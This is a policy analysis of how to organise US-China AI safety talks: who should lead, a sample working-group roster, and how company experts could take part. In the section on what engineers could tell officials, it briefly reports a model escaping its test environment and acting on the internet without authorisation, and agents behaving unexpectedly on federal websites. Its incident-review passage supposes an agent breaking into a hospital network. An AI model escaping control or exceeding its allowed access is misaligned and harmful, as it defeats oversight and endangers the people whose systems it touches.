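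But the Cyberspace Administration would be an awkward partner for Americans. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and many of its AI rules concern political content. The agency is both a Party body and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would have it take part as a state body. This would look better in Washington, though the same people would attend either way.

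China's security ministries and army should not send people to a civilian group, for the same reason that the NSA should stay away. They would still hear about the meetings, though. The army's Science and Technology Commission has teams in several Chinese cities that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses. Delegates from each country should assume that anything useful they say will reach the other country's military.

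A few senior leaders rank above all these bodies. Cai Qi is in effect Xi's chief of staff and ranks fifth on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. He also sits on the Party commissions for national security and for cyberspace, so a warning about AI could reach Xi through him very quickly. He Lifeng, a vice premier of lower rank, oversees finance and trade negotiations with the United States and has influence over the planning commission. Ding Xuexiang, another vice premier and a Standing Committee member, coordinates science and technology policy. None of the three is a technical expert on frontier models, and each controls only part of the system.

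### Why CAISI and CnAISDA are not counterparts

CnAISDA looks at first like CAISI's natural partner. It appeared around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, with support from senior figures such as Xue Lan and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its members include some of the Chinese institutions most concerned with severe AI risks. American and British visitors could easily take it for China's AI safety institute.

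CAISI is a government agency with its own testers, and its staff can speak for the Commerce Department within limits the department sets. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not, and it cannot commit its members or the Chinese government to anything.

Even small requests would cause trouble. If CAISI asked how Chinese testers had prepared their volunteers for a biological study, CnAISDA would have to find the member that ran the study, which might need a ministry's permission to answer. CAISI also works closely with American developers and takes part in classified testing. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers have comparable ties to developers or to the security ministries.

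American testers would do better to deal with individual members and other research institutes. Shanghai AI Lab, a CnAISDA member, published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in July 2025, and the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, is well known in the field. Another candidate is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng has served on the United Nations' AI advisory body, and Asia Society would treat his presence in the Chinese delegation as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the talks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be harder to include, because in 2025 Washington put it on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts exports of American technology.

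Scientists from these laboratories still could not speak for their government. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority. Until then, China could seat two people opposite CAISI, a tester from a laboratory and an official from the Cyberspace Administration. They would need time to get to know their American counterparts. According to Asia Society, CAISI and other U.S. officials have not seriously engaged with China's safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

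### Who leads in late 2026

In practice, trade negotiators lead the AI talks. China's commerce ministry described He Lifeng and Bessent as the "lead" for each side in the New York talks on AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times reported that follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations. Xinhua's public account, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026), gave AI only one sentence, after two paragraphs on who attended and what they said about trade.

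This is the clearest evidence that He is in charge on the Chinese side, but Beijing has not said publicly who does the daily work.

Bessent told CNBC after the New York talks that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's risks and how to communicate during an incident. Now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding of the main dangers, including non-state actors and agents that escape control. These are subjects for people who have studied how agents fail, and neither government has publicly named such a person to work under Bessent or He.

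The two leaders of the dialogue also discuss economic and trade matters with each other. On 6 November they held a video call with U.S. Trade Representative Greer, in which the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American economic restrictions, according to Yicai's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026). The short published account mentions only economic and trade matters. Ten days later Washington issued the new chip rule. If the Chinese government had wanted to protest by delaying the AI talks, He Lifeng could have done so in the same conversation.

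### Comparing the designs

Outside experts have proposed other arrangements, and the main choice is between three.

| Design | Who could get decisions | Who would know the technology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department with CAISI, facing the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration, within China | CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration | Weak access to both presidents |
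| Treasury, facing a vice premier | Bessent and He | Hardly anyone | The same people negotiate over trade |
| Political chairs above technical subgroups | The chairs | The subgroups | Depends on the chairs reading what the subgroups send |

Elmgren and Koh suggest an arrangement led by the State Department for their incident channel, modelled on the American nuclear risk centre, which has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI version could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, they would also consider putting the Cyberspace Administration in the lead, so that warnings reach technical staff without first passing through diplomats.

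A working group of officials from China's foreign ministry, the State Department and CAISI would work well for sending and receiving notices, but less well for changing how either country tests models. The foreign ministry cannot direct the planning commission or the security ministries, and neither State nor CAISI can direct American developers, so the group's recommendations would need a powerful sponsor.

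Putting Treasury in the lead gives the working group a sponsor. The R Street Institute objected to Treasury leading in May, the week before the Beijing summit. It accepted that Treasury should negotiate over tariffs and currencies, but wrote that the department "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It argued that Beijing had made a similar mistake in the Biden-era talks by sending diplomats instead of engineers.

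The usual argument for Bessent is that the president listens to him. This matters a good deal in an administration that forced out CAISI's director after four days, and it probably helps explain why the talks restarted. Asia Society thinks the Office of the National Cyber Director, which tried to lead the government's work on frontier models, has much less influence than Treasury.

Events since May support each side on a different point. Nothing in the September agreements limits American developers, so R Street's fear that finance officials would seek binding commitments has not come true. But there is no public sign of a technical meeting, as one would expect if the people in charge were busy with tariffs and had few experts on staff. Bessent seems good at getting an agreement to talk but less well placed to run the talks.

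The working group could have political chairs above technical subgroups. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials who have real authority with technical experts from the main agencies. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to take at least one or two years to emerge, with expert bodies comparing tests and political and security officials overseeing those bodies. Bessent and He could be the first chairs, since they already have the job. They could meet perhaps twice a year to settle disputes and approve new subjects.

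The chairs would need deputies who did not work on trade. Deputies from the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry could keep the calendar, prepare the agenda and call the next meeting. The subgroups could then continue if trade talks collapsed, unless one of the leaders ordered them to stop. This arrangement would also help the work outlast Bessent, since a new president would inherit scheduled meetings and career officials as well as a promise.

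Beijing might prefer a different chair, and before the September talks it was rumoured to be sending Cai Qi. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that someone so senior would make the meeting political, and they quote Paul Triolo's view that sending him would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". Cai could get a decision from Xi faster than He Lifeng could. But Cai outranks He and has no role in trade, so his closest American equivalent would be Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to whom Clayton's task force reports. Replacing both chairs would take the dialogue out of the trade talks and leave it with two leaders who have many other duties and are not used to dealing with each other.

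### A sample roster

The following hypothetical roster is for a subgroup on testing models for biological misuse, one of the better subjects for a civilian group to start with. Each side has seven members, few enough to fit around one table.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chair | A career official from the State Department | An official from the Foreign Ministry's arms control department |
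| Testing (two people) | Evaluators from CAISI | An evaluator from Shanghai AI Lab and one from the national cyber emergency centre |
| Biology | A biosecurity scientist from an Energy Department laboratory | A scientist from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Dealing with developers | An official from Clayton's task force | An official from the Cyberspace Administration who works on security assessments |
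| Protecting secrets | An officer who decides what is classified | An official responsible for state secrets |
| Link to the political chair | A member of Bessent's staff | A member of He Lifeng's staff |

The co-chairs should be career officials, because political appointees change too often to build a working relationship. Officials who protect secrets should also attend, so that they can approve a statement on the spot or tell a colleague to stop. Without them, every sensitive question would have to wait for an answer from the capital. Export control officials, intelligence officers and soldiers would not attend. Company experts could join particular sessions by invitation.

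Suppose the group spends a meeting on when a developer should repeat its biological tests. The evaluators compare cases and propose repeating the tests when the developer has given a model a large amount of new training in biology, or when users have found a way to get much better answers from it. The biologists check that the examples reveal nothing dangerous. The secrecy officials strike out one sentence about a classified American test, and the co-chairs send a one-page recommendation to Bessent and He.

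The two governments would then carry out the recommendation in different ways. The Cyberspace Administration could add the conditions to its security assessment, which would make them compulsory for Chinese services. Clayton's task force could ask American companies to follow them but could not require it, so some might refuse. The co-chairs should state this difference in the recommendation. Otherwise, Chinese officials might later conclude that Washington had broken its word.

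## What company experts would add, and on what terms

CAISI can test a new model when a company agrees, but the company's engineers built it, have run it for months and will often be the first to notice when it does something dangerous. Asia Society points out that small teams inside the leading laboratories hold most of the expertise in developing and testing frontier models, and argues that any agreement between the two governments will need a way to draw on them. But these experts work for companies that could gain or lose a lot from what the governments decide.

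So far the two governments seem to have held their talks without company experts. Nothing they published about the dialogue in September mentions a company, and there is no public sign that AI company staff attended the New York talks. The companies may have advised American officials in private, since they deal with those officials on many other matters.

Company leaders have mostly attended Trump-Xi meetings for the ceremonies. About 17 American executives went to Beijing with Trump in May, while the Chinese hosts left some of China's best-known business leaders off the dinner list, according to The Wire China's *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (2026). In September Trump invited the heads of AI and technology companies to a state dinner for Xi. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, complains that they came for a lavish meal,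 not to negotiate guardrails. Sources expected Chinese executives to travel with Xi but said the plans might be "more about optics" than results, according to The Star's *Tech, EV and aerospace executives likely to join Xi's US trip* (2026).

Other governments have given chief executives a more formal role. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to the G7 summit in June 2026, where they discussed regulation with the leaders over a working lunch. A working group would benefit more from the engineers who run safety tests and investigate failures than from chief executives.

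### What engineers could tell officials

Most of what outsiders know about recent AI incidents comes from the companies. In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and took unauthorized actions on the internet. Other OpenAI agents had behaved unexpectedly on the websites of federal agencies such as the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Prescott cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of unexpected model behavior. No duty officer could pass that many incidents to Beijing, but company engineers could help officials identify the few that might spread across borders or look like an attack.

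Engineers could also help officials keep secrets. Singer wants the U.S. government to work closely with frontier developers so that American delegates do not accidentally reveal intellectual property or national security information. Suppose an official explains that a biological test took three weeks because the testers first retrained the model on a certain kind of data. The official may think this only explains the schedule, but a Chinese engineer might learn from it how to improve a model. A company expert would probably notice the problem, and could also tell officials when a method they were guarding had already appeared in a public paper.

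Officials also need to know whether a promise is practical. If they agreed to send a full technical description within an hour of an incident, and engineers needed six hours to read the logs, the United States would break its promise the first time it used the channel.

### Commercial interests and rivalry

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council for shared rules on AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then add a global alert system and ways to verify promises. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that a few well-funded companies could meet such requirements most easily, and that both companies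 sell closed models.

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the same meeting that concentrating control of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He also had a commercial interest, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models. All three may have been sincere, but each recommended rules that would suit his company.

Officials could consult companies whose interests conflict. If OpenAI and Hugging Face both said that a test was useful, that would be better evidence than either company's word alone. Officials could also ask mainly about facts that engineers know and CAISI can check, such as how long it takes to find every running copy of an agent. Companies can argue about policy, such as whether open models should need a licence, in public like everyone else. Kimmel wants governments to use outside expertise but make the decisions themselves.

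A company that disliked the idea of fast warnings might still exaggerate how long they take to prepare, so officials would sometimes have to ask a competitor the same question.

Competitors may not want to talk in front of each other, though. The Center for American Progress describes the American and Chinese laboratories as competing fiercely among themselves. An OpenAI engineer would be reluctant to describe a weakness in the company's monitoring to someone from Google, let alone someone from Alibaba.

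The Frontier Model Forum is the best evidence that rival companies will share some information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members tell each other. The clearest known case is the classifier for nuclear questions that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration. According to Asia Society, the two are sharing their method with other developers through the Forum. This was probably an easy case, because being better at refusing questions about nuclear weapons attracts few customers. Companies are likely to share less when a safety method also improves their product.

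The Forum could send one expert on behalf of several companies, so officials would not have to choose among them. But it has no obvious Chinese counterpart, and Chinese companies disclose much less. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their regulators more than they tell the public. Even so, the American companies could easily end up providing most of the information in an exchange.

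### Spying, export law and government ties

Intelligence agencies on both sides would take an interest in any company engineer who attended. A former senior American official who takes part in unofficial talks with China on military AI told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting was surely collecting information on the Americans (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). The former official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to get information across and an intelligence report would do that faster.

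This attitude makes sense for a retired official who has decided beforehand what to say. It is less reassuring for an engineer who knows how a company trains its best model. The engineer could let something slip over dinner, or a foreign agency might try to recruit them. Companies could reduce the danger by sending people who work on safety tests and know little about training methods. Chow's former officials expect Washington to learn a good deal from the talks too, and Chinese companies presumably expect the same.

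Chinese technology companies seem wary. In July 2026 a commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China sent members on its first fact-finding visit there in seven years. They met officials and scholars but could not get meetings with some of the leading technology companies. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that analysts saw this as a sign that Beijing is becoming more selective in its AI diplomacy. The companies might treat an official working group differently, because the commission is known for criticizing China and its members arrived as Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

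Export law limits what American engineers may say. Under U.S. rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. Published information is exempt. General advice on organizing a test is probably safe, but company lawyers may want more certainty, especially if a delegate comes from an institution on the Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Controls that China proposed in October could put Chinese engineers in a similar position. Each government could deal with this by approving a written list of subjects before a meeting.

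American companies that agreed among themselves to delay their products could also be breaking competition law, and the presence of officials would not automatically protect them. Company experts should therefore describe what their companies do and leave any commitments to governments.

The companies' ties to their governments may worry the other side more than their commercial interests do. Asia Society thinks that close cooperation between Washington and the leading AI companies strengthens Beijing's belief that the companies are becoming part of the American national security state. Beijing could see Anthropic's nuclear work, which included tests in a top-secret setting, as proof. Anthropic's relationship with Washington is less comfortable than it looks from Beijing, since the Commerce Department forced the company to shut off two models in June. American officials would have similar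 suspicions about an engineer from Alibaba, because Chinese companies need regulators' approval to offer their models to the public.

Company experts' ties to their governments do less harm in official talks than in unofficial ones. Everyone at a government working group expects the other delegates to report to their governments. In unofficial talks, private experts are supposed to speak more freely, but company staff who fear upsetting their regulators may not.

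### Delegates: the Geneva experts of 1958

The simplest way to include company experts is to make them delegates. The Conference of Experts set a precedent during the Cold War. Scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. James Fisk, a senior executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side. Bell's parent company, AT&T, managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory for the U.S. government, so Moscow was dealing with an executive from a business with close military ties.

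The scientists took only about seven weeks to agree that roughly 170 monitoring stations on land and 10 on ships would have a good chance of detecting explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that might have been underground tests. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban the day after the conference ended. Talks opened on 31 October, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, a pause that lasted until 1961.

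In January 1959 the Americans presented data from new underground tests showing that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the scientists' agreement and suspected the Americans of looking for a way out. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

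The conference shows that technical experts from hostile countries can quickly reach a useful agreement that can change what leaders do. It also shows the danger of letting scientists set a number that governments will treat as final. AI models change much faster than seismology did, so delegates should attach a review date to any threshold they recommend. AT&T also had little commercial stake in a test ban, whereas an OpenAI delegate helping to decide when developers must repeat a safety test would be affecting costs for OpenAI and its competitors.

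### Advisers: nuclear safeguards and chemical plants

Company experts could instead advise their own government's delegates without meeting the other side. The work on nuclear safeguards suggests how well a company and an agency can combine their knowledge. The agency's specialists knew which nuclear technology questions were worrying, Anthropic knew how to build a classifier and run it on a working model, and neither had to share everything it knew. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifier distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

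American officials could describe this division of labour to their Chinese counterparts without showing them the classifier. Deciding whether to share the method itself is harder. Sharing it might stop terrorists from getting help from Chinese models, and China already has nuclear weapons. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and the details could leak to others. Officials would need advice from both Anthropic and the agency before deciding.

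The chemical industry advised governments in this way on a much larger scale. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies in several countries opened their plants for practice inspections. The inspections helped negotiators work out how to confirm that a plant was not making weapons while keeping its trade secrets safe, and the 1993 treaty contains detailed rules for protecting confidential information. The main American industry association then lobbied for the treaty, which the Senate approved in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

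The chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American exporters would have lost sales if the Senate had refused to ratify it. American drug companies thought inspections would bring them less benefit and more risk, and they objected to routine visits under a proposed addition to the Biological Weapons Convention. The U.S. government rejected that proposal in 2001, partly because it feared that companies' secrets would be exposed.

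Industry advice can make an agreement workable, but companies will put most effort into agreements that suit them. AI companies might well help design an incident channel, because an early warning from China could protect their own systems. They would have less reason to help with a rule that exposed their failures to customers.

### Unofficial talks

A separate Track 1.5 or Track 2 group would let company experts meet the other side without speaking for a government. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva, according to Firstpost (2024). IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024) reports that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, arranged the meetings. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*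 adds that the governments knew about them.

That headline is a little misleading, because the big Chinese companies were missing. DailyAI reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. The meetings show that American companies were willing to talk, but none of these accounts describes a result, and all of them rely on a single Financial Times report.

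Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel. The count is weak evidence of their value, and some of the 12 may not include American companies.

The American participants in the unofficial talks on military AI include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In one exercise, the two sides imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. They realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country that owned the weapon could show how carefully it had tested it. The former official said this persuaded the Chinese participants to go beyond general principles.

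The group later wrote definitions and guidelines for testing. Shanahan said the two sides had been talking past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. When they met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, they were working on standards for investigating accidents. The American members met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to report back.

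An anonymous participant in unofficial talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without them, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant has an obvious interest in crediting the talks. Unofficial talks probably do more to prepare governments to discuss a subject than to change what companies do.

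Not all such groups include people who build models. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner brought industry experts, scholars and former officials together in Beijing. The participants agreed on recommendations on subjects including AI and semiconductors, according to the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). But a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, a month before the official talks, seems to have relied on officials and think tanks. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists no AI company among the participants.

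### Written consultation and independent scientists

Governments can also ask for written advice. After the May summit, Washington invited public comments on the U.S.-China Board of Trade, including possible changes to tariffs on non-sensitive goods. Kimmel suggests doing the same for AI. Officials could ask which safety work would suffer if the other government took no part, what early signs of danger have appeared in the latest open models, and which good practices industry would like both governments to endorse.

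A consultation costs little to run, and it lets small companies and university researchers contribute alongside OpenAI. It also leaves a public record of what each company asked for. But Chinese officials could read every public comment, so companies would leave out anything sensitive. A consultation would also be too slow for an emergency. There is little evidence yet on whether the trade comments influenced the Board's work.

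Independent scientists and evaluators could supply some of the same expertise with fewer commercial interests. METR, for example, is an American nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. On the Chinese side, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed joint statements with Western scientists on "red lines" for AI. But such experts vary in their independence. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, and outside evaluators usually depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Outside experts would also rarely be the first to learn of an incident.

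American national laboratories could also organize unofficial talks. Camp and Bachman want them to do this, with more scientists and industry experts taking part. They single out a centre at Sandia, where they work. Its experience of monitoring agreements would be useful, but Chinese scientists might hesitate to visit a nuclear weapons laboratory after the espionage accusations of the 1990s.

### Terms for taking part

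| Arrangement | What it would do best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts as delegates | Answer technical questions on the spot | Companies help shape rules that affect their profits |
| Advisers outside the room | Catch accidental disclosures and impractical promises | They hear the other side only through officials |
| Separate Track 1.5 group | Let engineers compare published methods directly | It cannot commit governments, and Chinese companies may stay away |
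| Written consultation | Gather views from many companies and scientists | Slow, and too public for sensitive details |

Keeping company advisers outside the room looks like the best choice for most meetings. Godek and Elmgren would go further and put industry representatives in the subgroups of their proposed incident dialogue. That would save time, but CAISI's testers can conduct most technical conversations themselves if they can consult company engineers during breaks. An annual written consultation could help set the agenda, and a Track 1.5 group could try out subjects that officials are not ready to discuss.

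The advisers should include at least two competing developers, a company that depends on open models and an independent evaluator. Each should declare any financial interest in the subject. Officials should share what they learn from the Chinese side with all affected companies at the same time, so that advising the government gives no company an advantage over its competitors.

A review after a serious incident would justify an exception. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, OpenAI might be the only party with complete logs, and Chinese technicians would want to question someone who had read them. An OpenAI engineer should attend as a witness. Because the company would have reason to play down its mistakes, a CAISI evaluator should examine the logs first and sit beside the engineer.

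Beijing might not want to send company staff in return. Washington could accept scientists from Shanghai AI Lab instead, as long as they had tested the models under discussion. But in a review of an incident involving a Chinese model, American officials should ask for someone from the company that built it.
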